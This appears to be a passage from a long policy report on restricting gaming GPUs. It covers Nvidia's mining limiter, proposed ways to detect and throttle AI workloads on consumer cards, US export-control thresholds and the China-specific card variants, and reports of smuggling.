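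By a rough estimate, the limiter took hundreds of dollars off what an RTX 3060 was worth to a miner, but the card was still worth well over Nvidia's launch price of $329. In February 2021, according to Smith and Cutress, an RTX 3090 earned about $15 a day at 121 MH/s, or 12 cents per MH/s. If that rate held, and ignoring electricity, a miner who wanted to earn back the price of a card within six months could pay about $1,020 for an RTX 3060 that ran at 45 MH/s and about $570 for one limited to 25 MH/s. The estimate fits Smith and Cutress's prediction that the RTX 3060 would be no easier to find than Nvidia's other cards.

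If mining income fell by half, the same miner would pay only about $280 for the limited card but $510 for an unrestricted one. A gamer could then outbid the miner for the limited card, but perhaps not for the unrestricted one. So the limiter probably helped most when mining was moderately profitable. At the height of the boom it was too weak to keep miners away, and after the crash it was unnecessary. It became weaker still in August 2021, when miners recovered part of the lost mining speed, because it then reduced their income by only about 30% instead of half.

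Miners could also buy other cards. Until late May 2021, every other desktop card in the series was unrestricted, and the RTX 3060 Ti, which launched at $400, had more than twice the hash rate of a limited RTX 3060. The limiter may have helped some gamers get an RTX 3060 in those months by diverting miners to the RTX 3060 Ti, which gamers also wanted.

The limiter worked better technically than its critics expected. A mistake by Nvidia undid the first version within weeks, but the second kept miners below full Ethereum speed for about a year, and miners never fully defeated the third before Ethereum mining ended. Miners took just over fourteen months from the RTX 3060's launch to restore full speed on most cards. The limiter lasted that long because of several advantages that had little to do with Nvidia's skill.

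Nvidia's limiter had to recognise only one algorithm, the one used to mine Ethereum. Ethereum was by far the most profitable currency to mine on a GPU, so Nvidia could ignore other currencies and still remove much of miners' reason for buying a card. A limiter covering dozens of algorithms would have been much more likely to miss mining software or slow down unrelated programs.

That algorithm also hardly changed. The table grew, but the card always read 64 rows of 128 bytes per guess. Miners couldn't alter this pattern to escape detection, because the rest of the network would have rejected their results. Ethereum's developers could have changed the algorithm, but only by getting the whole network to switch at once. EIP-1057, which Ethereum never adopted, proposed an algorithm that would have changed part of its arithmetic about every two minutes. This was meant to defeat specialised chips,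 and it might also have confused a limiter. But the new algorithm would still have read from a large table 64 times per guess, and Nvidia might have been able to recognise that.

The timing was the biggest piece of luck. When NiceHash restored full speed in May 2022, Ethereum's price had fallen to half its peak and, by Cibean's estimate, most cards needed close to a year to earn back their cost. About four months later, on 15 September 2022, Ethereum stopped using mining and began to rely on people who put up their own coins as a deposit, a change its developers had planned for years. *Mining algorithms*, a page on Ethereum's website, now describes Ethash for historical interest only.

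If Ethereum mining had continued and Ethereum's price had recovered, millions of Nvidia cards on the market would have had limiters that no longer worked. Nvidia could have released a stricter driver, but miners would have had no reason to install it.

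## Whether a card could recognise and slow AI work

Nvidia's mining limiter had to recognise only one algorithm, which miners couldn't change. AI developers constantly rewrite their programs, and a chatbot's answers are just as useful if a new version reads memory in a different order. AI programs all use matrix multiplication, but so do games, video tools and scientific simulations.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that AI has no distinct hardware or software component that a government could restrict without also impeding ordinary computing. This seems right, but researchers have had some success in recognising AI from the pattern a running program leaves in a card's power draw, memory use and arithmetic. How well this would work on a gaming card depends on whether the maker wants to slow all AI, only training, only large models, or only groups of cards working together.

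### All AI

A card could try to recognise AI work from the mix of operations it runs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, mentions the share of multiply-and-add operations among all instructions as one possible sign. The card could also measure how busy its tensor cores are. But games that use DLSS run a neural network for every frame, and many video editors use neural networks too, so the limiter would have to allow some of this work.

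Some AI programs would easily stay within that allowance. Suppose an RTX 5090 runs a chatbot with 7 billion weights, or 14GB, for a single user, at the 128 tokens per second that its memory speed allows. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token, which comes to

$$128 \times 2 \times 7 \times 10^9 \approx 1.8 \times 10^{12}$$

operations per second, or 1.8 TFLOPS. That is less than 1% of the 209.5 TFLOPS that the card's tensor cores can manage with 32-bit totals. A detector that looked for heavy matrix arithmetic would miss this chatbot and might slow a game instead. It would have a better chance with a server that answers many users at once, because such a server does more arithmetic each time it reads the weights.

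The chatbot's memory traffic is more distinctive because the card reads the same 14GB over and over. But compressing the model changes that figure, and many newer models use only some of their weights for each token, so the card reads a different selection each time.

Nvidia may already have tried to detect and slow AI work on the RTX 5090 D, its version of the card for China. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* relays a claim from the Chinese forum Chiphell that the driver limits performance when it detects mining or AI inference (running a finished model), apparently after three seconds. The same forum user said that generative AI was unaffected, which is odd because chatbots and image generators work by inference. These claims come from one forum post, which is weak evidence. Digital Trends pointed out before the launch that Nvidia could slow the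 tensor cores instead, but that this would also affect DLSS.

A card that recognised AI correctly would still need a way to slow it. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) simulated restricting different parts of an A100 accelerator. Cutting its main on-chip cache to an eighth of its size slowed the processing of a user's prompt by 80%, but the writing of the answer by only 3%. Making the cache eight times slower to respond slowed the writing more than the prompt processing, so a limiter would probably need both controls. Their design relies on a separate mechanism to trigger the slowdown. They ran language-model workloads, but games depend on the cache too, so triggering the slowdown by mistake could make a game unplayable.

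### Training only

Training a model is easier to recognise than running one. The card makes predictions from a batch of examples, works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, and updates the weights. Working backwards takes about twice as much arithmetic as making the predictions, so training needs roughly three times as much energy per token as running the model. It also uses more memory and can last for weeks.

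In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether a GPU's own readings are enough to identify training. Once per second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power draw, temperature, memory in use and traffic through the slot. Their 1,404 runs covered nine GPU models, three of which were GeForce products: the RTX 5090, the RTX 5080 and the laptop version of the RTX 4050. In 867 runs the GPU was training a model, and in 352 it was running a finished one. The other 185 were mostly scientific simulations, mining, rendering, video processing and idle GPUs.

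They then taught a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to tell training from other work. It was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other work as training. The categories of other work didn't include games, so the false alarm rate for gamers might be higher or lower.

The classifier was less reliable on some gaming cards. When Rahman and Tajdari trained and tested it on one GPU model at a time, it scored at least 99.4% on every data-centre GPU, but 97.6% on the RTX 5090 and 95.1% on the laptop card. A classifier trained on a single gaming card was often less than 50% accurate on a data-centre GPU. But one trained on eight models was over 99% accurate on the ninth. Nvidia could easily collect examples from all its cards, so differences between models probably wouldn't be an obstacle.

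Ansari cites an older accuracy figure of 95% for classifiers trained on collections such as MIT's Supercloud data, but it is less useful for judging the effect on gamers. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) describes the labelled part of that data as 3,430 jobs using ten neural networks. Because these jobs are all AI work, they can't be used to measure how often a detector would mistake a game for AI.

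Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured power from outside the GPU by clamping a probe around the power cables of one H200 accelerator. They made 930 five-second recordings at ten million measurements per second. Their detector distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen before. Weight updates were particularly recognisable because they caused a short dip in power.

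Ordinary changes in training methods can make this signal harder to detect. For example, training only a small addition to a frozen model shortens the update. Deliberate disguise makes detection harder still. Rahman and Tajdari tested disguises designed with knowledge of an earlier classifier, and a later version that hadn't seen those disguises caught between 43% and 87% of them.

A limiter on training would slow students and hobbyists who train small models at home. It would not affect companies that only run finished models, which probably make up a large part of the market for servers full of RTX 5090s.

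### Large models only

A card can easily measure how much memory a program uses. A maker could, for example, slow any program that spends an hour using more than 24GB of an RTX 5090's 32GB. Few games would be affected, because most have to run on cards with much less memory. The rule might also slow work on a film studio's 3D scene or a large simulation.

But memory use is a poor guide to the size of a model. A model with 32 billion weights would stay under that limit if compressed to 4 bits per weight, while an uncompressed one with 7 billion could exceed it when working on a long text. Owners can also split a model between cards, so seven cards could share a 140GB model and hold only 20GB each.

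The maker would also have to keep revising what it counts as "large". Ansari notes that developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability, so a limit that catches capable models now may miss equally capable ones in a few years.

### Many cards working together

A limit on using several cards together would affect gamers the least, since few games can use more than one. The Chiphell user claimed that the RTX 5090 D has such a limit. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D For China Spotted With Crypto And AI Locks* notes that several cards together are still useful for mining and AI. The people slowed by mistake would mostly be artists and scientists who use several cards for rendering and simulations.

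A graphics driver can count the cards in a computer, and each card can measure its traffic through the slot. Rahman and Tajdari found that training was harder to hide when several data-centre GPUs shared the work. Their classifier detected at least 99.6% of this shared training, even when they disguised it in ways the classifier had not been trained on.

Cards that each run their own copy of a small model don't need to communicate, so their traffic looks like traffic from separate computers. The owner could also put each card in its own computer, so no driver would detect more than one card.

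Some newer training methods also need less bandwidth. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections, and one project's computers exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, cite research from Google DeepMind that cut the necessary bandwidth about a hundredfold. If two cards would normally exchange 2GB after every training step, this would reduce that to an average of 20MB, which even a slow connection of 2GB per second can carry in a hundredth of a second.

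### Readings that the owner controls

A detector needs accurate readings, but the owner of a home computer controls its operating system and could install a modified driver that reports false ones. Rahman and Tajdari say their method needs a chip that protects its readings from tampering, signs them before sending them out and checks that the monitoring software is genuine. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe doesn't depend on the driver, but somebody would have to install it in the owner's computer and make sure it stayed there.

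Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, looked for a method that works even if neither the computer nor the GPU is trustworthy. An outside computer sends the GPU a task and times the answer, which should arrive late if the GPU is busy with other work. They tried four tasks:

- A hashing puzzle, similar to mining, that also needs a lot of memory.
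- A long chain of squarings of very large numbers. Each step depends on the previous one, so the GPU can't finish a chain faster by dividing it up.
- A puzzle built on multiplying matrices with 32,768 rows and columns. One such multiplication takes about 35 trillion individual multiplications and keeps the tensor cores busy.
- A memory test, in which the GPU stores a large block of random data and has to use it whenever a request arrives. If the owner has moved the block to the computer's main memory to make room for a model, the answer takes longer.

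They tested these tasks on two data-centre GPUs, the T4 and the H100, but not on any gaming cards. On the T4, a language model that took up 9GB delayed the hashing puzzle more than one that took up 2GB. On the H100, the memory test, which used a 60GB block, took over 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in main memory.

Monfared and colleagues say they haven't quantified false positives or false negatives, and they left formal thresholds to future work. The 350-millisecond gap is large, but it separates two conditions they set up themselves, and telling those apart is much easier than judging a stranger's computer. The three puzzles also detect only that a GPU is busy, so a demanding game would presumably delay the answers too.

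The memory test is more specific, because it limits how much memory is left for a model. But to leave 16GB for games on an RTX 5090, it would have to fill the other 16GB with random data, and the maker could achieve much the same thing by selling a card with 16GB. Home computers are also switched off for much of the day, so a missing answer wouldn't be evidence of AI use.

### False alarms among ten million cards

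Suppose people own 10 million cards of some model and 1% of them are in AI servers. Suppose also that a detector catches 95% of the cards in servers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | In AI servers | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| All cards | 100,000 | 9,900,000 |
| Flagged | 95,000 | 99,000 |
| Not flagged | 5,000 | 9,801,000 |

The detector is right about 99% of all cards, but more than half of the cards it flags are false alarms. For nine flags out of ten to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of the other cards. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9% of training and had a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. With those rates, the detector would flag about 98,900 cards correctly and 303,000 wrongly. (This is only a rough comparison, because their classifier looks for training, not for servers.)

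The same detector would be more useful where AI use is common. If 10% of the cards were in AI servers, it would flag 950,000 correctly and 90,000 wrongly, so about 91% of its flags would be right.

A real card would also check its workload repeatedly. With a check every 30 seconds, three hours of gaming would include 360 checks. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, only about 3% of these sessions would be free of false alarms. The maker could fix this by requiring many flags in a row, but that wouldn't help the player of a game that always looks like AI work, because those errors aren't independent.

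The example also assumes that nobody runs AI at home. If 5% of the owners outside data centres do, and the detector catches their AI use equally well, it will flag about 470,000 of their cards, nearly five times as many as it flags in servers. Better accuracy can't solve this, because a model does the same calculations at home as in a data centre.

A false alarm matters more when the response is automatic. A cloud company that finds a suspicious server can ask the customer about it, but an automatic limiter slows the card immediately, and the owner may never find out why.

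### Limits that don't need to recognise AI

A maker could instead limit how much a chip computes or which chips it can communicate with, whatever program is running. These limits are hardware-enabled mechanisms, functions built into a chip that report, verify or limit its use. Researchers mostly propose them for data-centre accelerators. But O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that chip companies could benefit too, since some customers have connected large numbers of gaming cards to train AI in breach of Nvidia's terms.

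**Metering.** A meter counts the operations that a chip performs. Suppose a company uses 100 RTX 5090s to train a model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work backwards, so the total is

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times 10^{12} = 4.2 \times 10^{22}$$

operations. At full tensor speed this would take 23 days, and each card's meter would rise by $4.2 \times 10^{20}$. A gamer who plays for three hours a day at half the card's ordinary speed would reach the same count in about two years. The meter therefore needs a clock as well.

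Even a meter with a clock would miss some AI work. The single-user chatbot at 1.8 TFLOPS would perform fewer operations in 24 hours than the gamer's card does in three hours. A meter that counted hours of use would detect the chatbot, but it would also count every hour of gaming.

**Renewable licences.** O'Gara and colleagues describe "offline licensing", in which a chip can do a set amount of work before it needs a new licence. Renewal could work as follows:

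1. The chip generates a random number.
2. The owner sends this number to the licensing authority, over the internet or on a memory stick.
3. The authority uses a secret key to sign the number together with a new allowance.
4. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, then adds the allowance.

The random number prevents the owner from using an old licence twice. Ansari describes a design that repeats the licence check in up to 10,000 places on a chip, with fewer than 40,000 transistors in each. All the copies together would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. In another proposal, a GPU drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which lets Intel remotely activate extra features on server processors, as a commercial precedent.

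A gaming card might come with a free allowance of 100 hours of heavy use per month. Someone who plays for three hours a day would use about 90. A server that runs all day needs about 720, so its owner would have to buy extra hours or use more than seven cards to do the work of one. The allowance would separate most gamers from most servers without the card having to recognise any program.

It would also cut off people who play games for five hours a day or render films overnight. The authority could give them more hours, but a private home has no trusted operator to confirm what the card is doing, so the authority would have to take the owner's word or ask for evidence, which is intrusive. If the authority later closed or refused to renew the licence, the owner would be left with a very slow card.

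**Link limits.** O'Gara and colleagues also describe a "fixed set", a group of chips that can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. A more flexible version lets a regulator change the number of chips that may connect. A gaming card could be a fixed set of one, which would need neither a licence nor an operator.

Nvidia's block on direct transfer between gaming cards already does part of this. But cards can still exchange data through the computer's main memory, and a card can't detect whether the data it sends there will go on to another card. Slowing all its traffic would harm game performance. Ansari mentions a US proposal to limit AI chips to transferring less than 1GB per second outside their group. At that speed, a game would need at least eight seconds to load 8GB of textures.

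Ansari rated how close such mechanisms are to working on AI chips. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering but no basic research, "requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means nobody has a clear way to build it.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | What it would need in a private home |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising workloads | Deployable now with cooperative operators; near-term against evasion | Readings that the owner can't alter, and tests on games |
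| Metering on the chip | Requires R&D | A counter and clock that the owner can't reset, and someone to read them |
| Renewable licences | Near-term with existing security features; requires R&D to resist strong attackers | An issuer, a way to renew offline, and a plan in case the issuer closes |
| Remote slowdown or shutdown | Requires R&D; politically speculative | A reliable connection, and legal authority over a card that someone else owns |
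| Link limits | Near-term for a building's equipment; speculative inside the chip | A limit inside the chip, because nobody inspects the cables |

Ansari published these ratings in April 2026 and wrote that nobody had systematically tested workload detectors against evasion. Rahman and Tajdari did so two months later. Al Ramiah and colleagues are more optimistic about licences, which they think makers could add to existing chips through firmware updates after less than a year of research, but they rate that version's resistance to tampering as low. A gaming card needs the more secure version because its owner can experiment on it indefinitely, and anyone who finds a way around the licence can publish it.

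### Cards already sold

New chip designs don't change the cards that people already own. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip metering, and that the metering would take another four years to become widespread enough. If the companies started at the end of 2026, it would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The estimate is for AI chips, and gaming cards could take longer if gamers replace theirs less often than data centres do.

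There seems to be no public count of how many gaming cards are in use or how old they are. If owners replaced a tenth of them at random each year, only about a third of the cards in use would have the new design after four years. Many of the replaced cards would go to new owners, who could include AI companies. A restriction on new cards would make the unrestricted ones more valuable, particularly those with a lot of memory, such as the RTX 3090, 4090 and 5090. This extra value would gradually shrink as newer chips did more work for the same electricity.

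The maker could try to restrict old cards through a driver or firmware update, but owners would have to install it. Gamers eventually need new drivers for new games, while an AI server that runs the same few programs can keep its old driver for years. The update would therefore mostly reach gamers, whom it was supposed to protect.

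## Export controls on gaming cards

Export rules apply before a card reaches its user, so they don't depend on detecting AI work. The United States first restricted AI chips this way in October 2022. That version covered only chips that combined high speed with very fast links to other chips, so it didn't cover gaming cards, which lack such links. Nvidia reduced the link speed of its A100 accelerator and continued selling it in China as the A800.

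A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, dropped the condition about links. Its new rule took effect on 17 November 2023 and restricted a gaming card, the RTX 4090, for the first time. BIS wanted to cover chips that were useful for training advanced AI with military applications, and the RTX 4090 was fast enough to be included.

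### Data-centre chips and other chips

The rule depends on how fast a chip is and on whether its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. BIS measures speed as Total Processing Performance (TPP), the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For data-centre chips, BIS also considers performance density, TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

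| TPP | Designed or marketed for data centres | Not designed or marketed for data centres |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Licence | Licence, or advance notice if BIS doesn't object |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | Licence, advance notice or neither, depending on density | No restriction under this rule |
| Under 1,600 | No restriction under this rule | No restriction under this rule |

In the middle row, whether a chip needs a licence can depend more on the market it is sold to than on its speed. Nvidia used the same chip design for the L4, a small data-centre accelerator, and the GeForce RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card. Based on Nvidia's published speeds, the L4 has a TPP of about 1,940 and a density of 6.6. It needs a licence for China because the rule covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The RTX 4070 Ti has a higher TPP, nearly 2,570, but doesn't need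 a licence because it isn't sold as a data-centre chip.

"Designed or marketed" refers to the maker's intent, so GeForce cards don't become data-centre chips just because a company fills a warehouse with them. Nvidia can also cite its driver licence, which forbids data-centre use, as evidence that it doesn't market the cards for that purpose. BIS evidently wasn't satisfied with the phrase, because it asked the public how to define such chips more precisely.

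A gaming card with a TPP above 4,800 can still reach China legally. BIS created License Exception NAC (Notified Advanced Computing) for what it called consumer-grade chips with AI capabilities, and also for some weaker data-centre chips. An exporter to China uses it as follows:

1. It gets a written purchase order from the customer.
2. It notifies BIS before the first shipment under that order.
3. It waits 25 days while BIS and other agencies consider the risk to national security.
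4. If they don't object, it receives a confirmation number and can ship the cards. If they do, it can't use the exception.

The exporter can then apply for an ordinary licence, but under the 2023 rule BIS generally reviews applications for China with a presumption of denial. The exception never covers military users.

BIS could legally allow a shipment of RTX 4090s or 5090s to China, although news reports usually describe the cards as banned there. Nvidia has designed slower versions of both cards for China, which suggests that it doesn't expect BIS to allow the originals.

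### Calculating TPP

A chip can work at several levels of precision, and BIS uses whichever gives the highest TPP. It also ignores a shortcut called sparsity, in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a matrix and so doubles its advertised speed. The RTX 4090 manages 330.3 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic without that shortcut, so its TPP is

$$330.3 \times 16 \approx 5{,}285$$

The chip is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 bits, and four times as fast at 4 bits, so multiplying its operations per second by the number of bits gives the same result at each precision.

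The table applies the same method to other cards. Nvidia advertises 2,375 trillion 4-bit operations per second for the two RTX 5090 D versions. That figure includes the shortcut, so the calculation uses half of it.

| Card | Calculation | TPP | Compared with 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 330.3 × 16 | 5,285 | 10% above |
| RTX 4090 D | 294.2 × 16 | 4,707 | 2% below |
| RTX 5090 | 419 × 16 | 6,704 | 40% above |
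| RTX 5090 D | 1,187.5 × 4 | 4,750 | 1% below |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | 1,187.5 × 4 | 4,750 | 1% below |
| RTX 5080 | 225.1 × 16 | 3,602 | 25% below |
| Radeon RX 9070 XT | 195 × 16 | 3,120 | 35% below |

AMD has never needed a special gaming card for China, because none of its gaming cards comes close to the threshold. So far the rule affects only Nvidia's most expensive GeForce cards. BIS said it exempted slower non-data-centre chips so that the rule wouldn't cover more of them over time, but the threshold is fixed and gaming cards keep getting faster. The RTX 5080's TPP is about 15% higher than that of its 2022 predecessor, the RTX 4080. Two more increases of that size would bring Nvidia's second-best gaming card to about 4,800.

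TPP is a rough guide to how well a card trains AI. Nvidia limits the RTX 4090's speed when it keeps totals in 32-bit precision, so the card reaches only 165.2 TFLOPS in typical training. At that speed its TPP would be 2,643, well below the control threshold. But BIS counts the faster mode, so Nvidia's existing restriction didn't help the card comply.

### How Nvidia got under the line

Nvidia launched the RTX 4090 D at the end of 2023, a few weeks after the rule took effect. The card has 114 of the chip's blocks of cores enabled, compared with 128 on the ordinary RTX 4090, and the same rated clock speed. This cut the TPP by 11%, just enough to comply. It also cut the card's speed at ordinary arithmetic by 11%, so gamers in China got a slightly slower card.

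Nvidia made a narrower cut with the RTX 5090 D in January 2025. It reduced the tensor speed by 29% but kept all the cores, the 32GB of memory and the memory speed of the RTX 5090. The ordinary cores did not need slowing because they reach 104.8 TFLOPS at 32 bits, a TPP of only 3,354. This is close to McAfee's ideal of a restriction that spares the buyers who pay less, although here a government set the limit. Slowing the tensor cores was enough to satisfy the rule, so Nvidia did not need the AI detector that one Chiphell user claimed to have found in the card.

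An AI company can make up for the lost speed by buying more cards, because the rule limits the speed of each chip but not how many a customer may buy. About 1.4 RTX 5090 Ds have the same tensor speed as one RTX 5090. For a chatbot with a single user, the company may not need any extra cards. That work depends mostly on memory speed, which is the same on both cards, so either card can produce up to about 128 tokens per second with a 14GB model.

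The RTX 5090 D V2, released in August 2025, has 24GB of memory and reads it at 1,344GB per second. With the same model, it can generate at most about 96 tokens per second. Nvidia didn't publicly explain the change, but the US government had told it in April 2025 that it needed licences to export chips with high memory or link speeds to China. Press reports later put the limit on memory speed at 1,400GB per second. If those reports were right, Nvidia again kept a card just under a US limit, this time one that affects companies running finished models.

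### The exemption that BIS offered to consider

In the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also asked for ideas about chips that could handle small AI tasks but not help train the largest models. A chip with a suitable built-in limit might then be exempt from the export rule.

BIS gave the example of a product with up to 256 AI accelerators and fast connections between them. The product would be unable to exchange more than 1GB per second with anything outside it, in at least one direction. Each device would prove to the others that it belonged to the group by signing messages with a secret key stored in a tamper-proof part of the chip. This is the link limit that Ansari described.

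The limit would make it very slow to train a large model across several such groups. If two groups each held a copy of a model with 70 billion weights, they would normally exchange about 140GB of corrections after every step, which would take 140 seconds at 1GB per second. Newer training methods that exchange results only occasionally would make the limit much less effective. A single group of 256 H100 accelerators is also powerful, with a combined TPP of about 4 million, roughly equal to that of 600 RTX 5090s.

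BIS wanted proposals that would be hard to circumvent, with estimates of how much they would cost, how long they would take and whether anyone would buy the resulting chips. A gamer who uses one card would lose nothing by buying one that couldn't join a cluster, so Nvidia could in principle sell a full-speed RTX 5090 in China under such an exemption. But BIS would have to trust that nobody could remove the limit from a card that its owner can take apart at home. The main changes in the bureau's latest rule, of November 2026, do not include such an exemption.

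### How much gaming cards could help Chinese AI

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, examined whether the lenient treatment of gaming cards undermines the controls. Its paper *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, written before OpenAI released GPT-5, concluded that Chinese organisations were probably already using American-designed gaming cards for small and medium-sized AI jobs. It relied on news reports of Chinese workshops that changed the memory or shape of cards to suit data centres, and of resellers who stockpiled such cards. These reports show that there was a market, but not how much of China's AI work ran on gaming cards.

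The researchers then simulated what would happen up to 2035 if somebody in China tried to collect as many cards as possible. They considered three scenarios:

- The buyer imports cards legally but avoids buying so many that the US tightens its rules. IAPS considered this likely if China struggled to make its own chips and US policy on gaming cards stayed much the same.
- The buyer spends enormous sums and keeps broad access to the market. IAPS thought this implausible because the US would react, and used it as an upper limit.
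- The US enforces its rules better, so the buyer gets fewer cards legally and has to smuggle others.

Across the scenarios, a well-funded buyer might build a supercomputer from hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number by roughly two-thirds. IAPS expected the stockpile to provide at most about a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips. The stockpile would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly, but not to keep up with the best American models.

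The claim about GPT-4 is easy to believe. Outside estimates put its training at about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Suppose a company had 100,000 RTX 5090s and achieved a fifth of their peak speed with 32-bit totals. The training would take

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{25}}{100{,}000 \times 209.5 \times 10^{12} \times 0.2} \approx 4.8 \times 10^{6}$$

seconds, or about 55 days. In October 2026 TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* put the usual price of an RTX 5090 at more than $7,000, so the cards alone would cost over $700 million, and they could draw 57 megawatts. However, GPT-4 came out in 2023, and current models are far better, so matching it would no longer be much of an achievement.

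IAPS also estimated that gaming cards offered three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar as data-centre GPUs. The RTX 5090's price has since risen to about three and a half times its launch level, which could remove most or all of that advantage. IAPS expected data-centre GPUs to be about three times as fast as gaming cards at training large models in 2025 and five times as fast by 2035, which should weaken the case for building a giant cluster of gaming cards.

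Despite these risks, IAPS recommended keeping the distinction between data-centre and consumer chips for now. Chip designers can adjust a product to fall just outside a purely technical definition, and the researchers knew of no proposal that would withstand this. The D versions support their argument. If BIS lowered the threshold for gaming cards to 4,000, Nvidia could slow the tensor cores again. If it applied the data-centre limits to everything, it would restrict the RTX 4070 Ti and many other ordinary gaming cards.

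IAPS wanted BIS to use its discretion instead. It recommended that BIS refuse NAC requests for companies on US blacklists and for any future gaming card that is very good at large AI jobs, track how many cards reach China, and require exporters to investigate their customers. It also wanted Congress to make clear that BIS can restrict gaming cards, and to raise the bureau's budget from $191 million to $223 million. These proposals depend heavily on BIS having enough staff to judge individual cases, and IAPS described the bureau as understaffed and reliant on outdated tools.

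IAPS also asked GPU makers to refuse warranties, support and software updates to anyone in a country of concern whom they suspected of using gaming cards in a data centre, and to differentiate those cards more clearly from accelerators. Nvidia already has a commercial reason to keep the two products distinct, but IAPS warned that this incentive could reverse if gaming cards became a chip maker's only way to earn money from Chinese AI companies. Nvidia is now close to that position. Its latest forecast assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China, so a Chinese AI company that buys an RTX 5090 D is a customer Nvidia would otherwise have lost.

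### The law since 2025

US policy changed direction several times after the 2023 rule. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. At the same time, BIS published guidance on how companies could avoid supplying smugglers. BIS listed warning signs, such as a customer unknown before the controls began, and advised sellers to find out who would use the chips and where.

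In January 2026 BIS relaxed its licensing policy for China. It promised to judge applications individually, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500GB per second. The change was mainly for Nvidia's H200 accelerator. The RTX 5090 is well below both limits, with a TPP of 6,704 and bandwidth of 1,792GB per second, so a gaming card could qualify too. But the licence conditions, which include testing by an independent US laboratory and a cap on sales to China relative to US sales, suit large orders of accelerators. Little seems to have changed for gamers. In October 2026 TechSpot still described the standard RTX 5090 as restricted from export to mainland China.

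The newest rule closes a gap in the controls on cloud computing. A Chinese company that can't import a chip may still rent one in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the rule aims to stop companies from using such arrangements to get around the limits on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

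*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the rule's licence requirements. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres already providing that much have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for certain American companies there.

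Morrison Foerster doesn't discuss gaming cards, but the rule covers the same class of chips as the 2023 controls, which includes the RTX 5090 because of its speed. On a plain reading, a host abroad would cross the threshold if it rented about 1,800 RTX 5090s or about 760 H100s to Chinese companies. The RTX 5090 D is outside the class, so a host could apparently rent out any number of those. The effect on gamers in the five additional countries depends on whether exceptions such as NAC let shops there import the RTX 5090 as before.

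### Gaming cards on the black market

Most reports about smuggled GPUs concern accelerators, but at least one also names gaming cards. Connor (2026) reports that US prosecutors accused the chief executive of a California technology company of sending servers worth over $300 million to China with false paperwork. The alleged scheme involved RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 cards, although their share of the total is unclear. The prosecutors have yet to prove these accusations.

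Gaming cards can also reach Chinese buyers through ordinary online sales. TechPowerUp's *Customer Discovers Hardware-less ZOTAC GeForce RTX 5090 Package* (June 2025) noted that Chinese auction sites were reportedly offering Zotac's standard RTX 5090, not the D version. The article was mainly about an American customer who bought a box for the same card from Micro Center, a chain of computer shops, and found no card in it. Micro Center traced the problem to a supplier. Cards can therefore disappear before they reach a shop, but nobody has shown that the missing cards were the ones on sale in China.

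The 2023 rule left an obvious opening for smuggling by letting companies headquartered outside the restricted countries continue to have advanced chips assembled and tested in those countries, as long as the finished products were for customers elsewhere. BIS set this permission to expire at the end of 2025. Until then, a factory in China could legally build cards that it couldn't sell to local customers, so a smuggler there could divert them without moving anything across a border.

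For *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), reporters from the hardware review site GamersNexus interviewed middlemen who connect buyers and sellers across Asia, and visited repair shops that take valuable chips off the broken boards of restricted GPUs and modify them by hand. The reporters pointed out that this trade breaks American law, not Chinese law, so people in China can do it fairly openly. Their investigation adds detail to the earlier accounts of workshops that rebuild RTX 4090s, but it can't show how many cards enter China.

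### Identification at the shop counter

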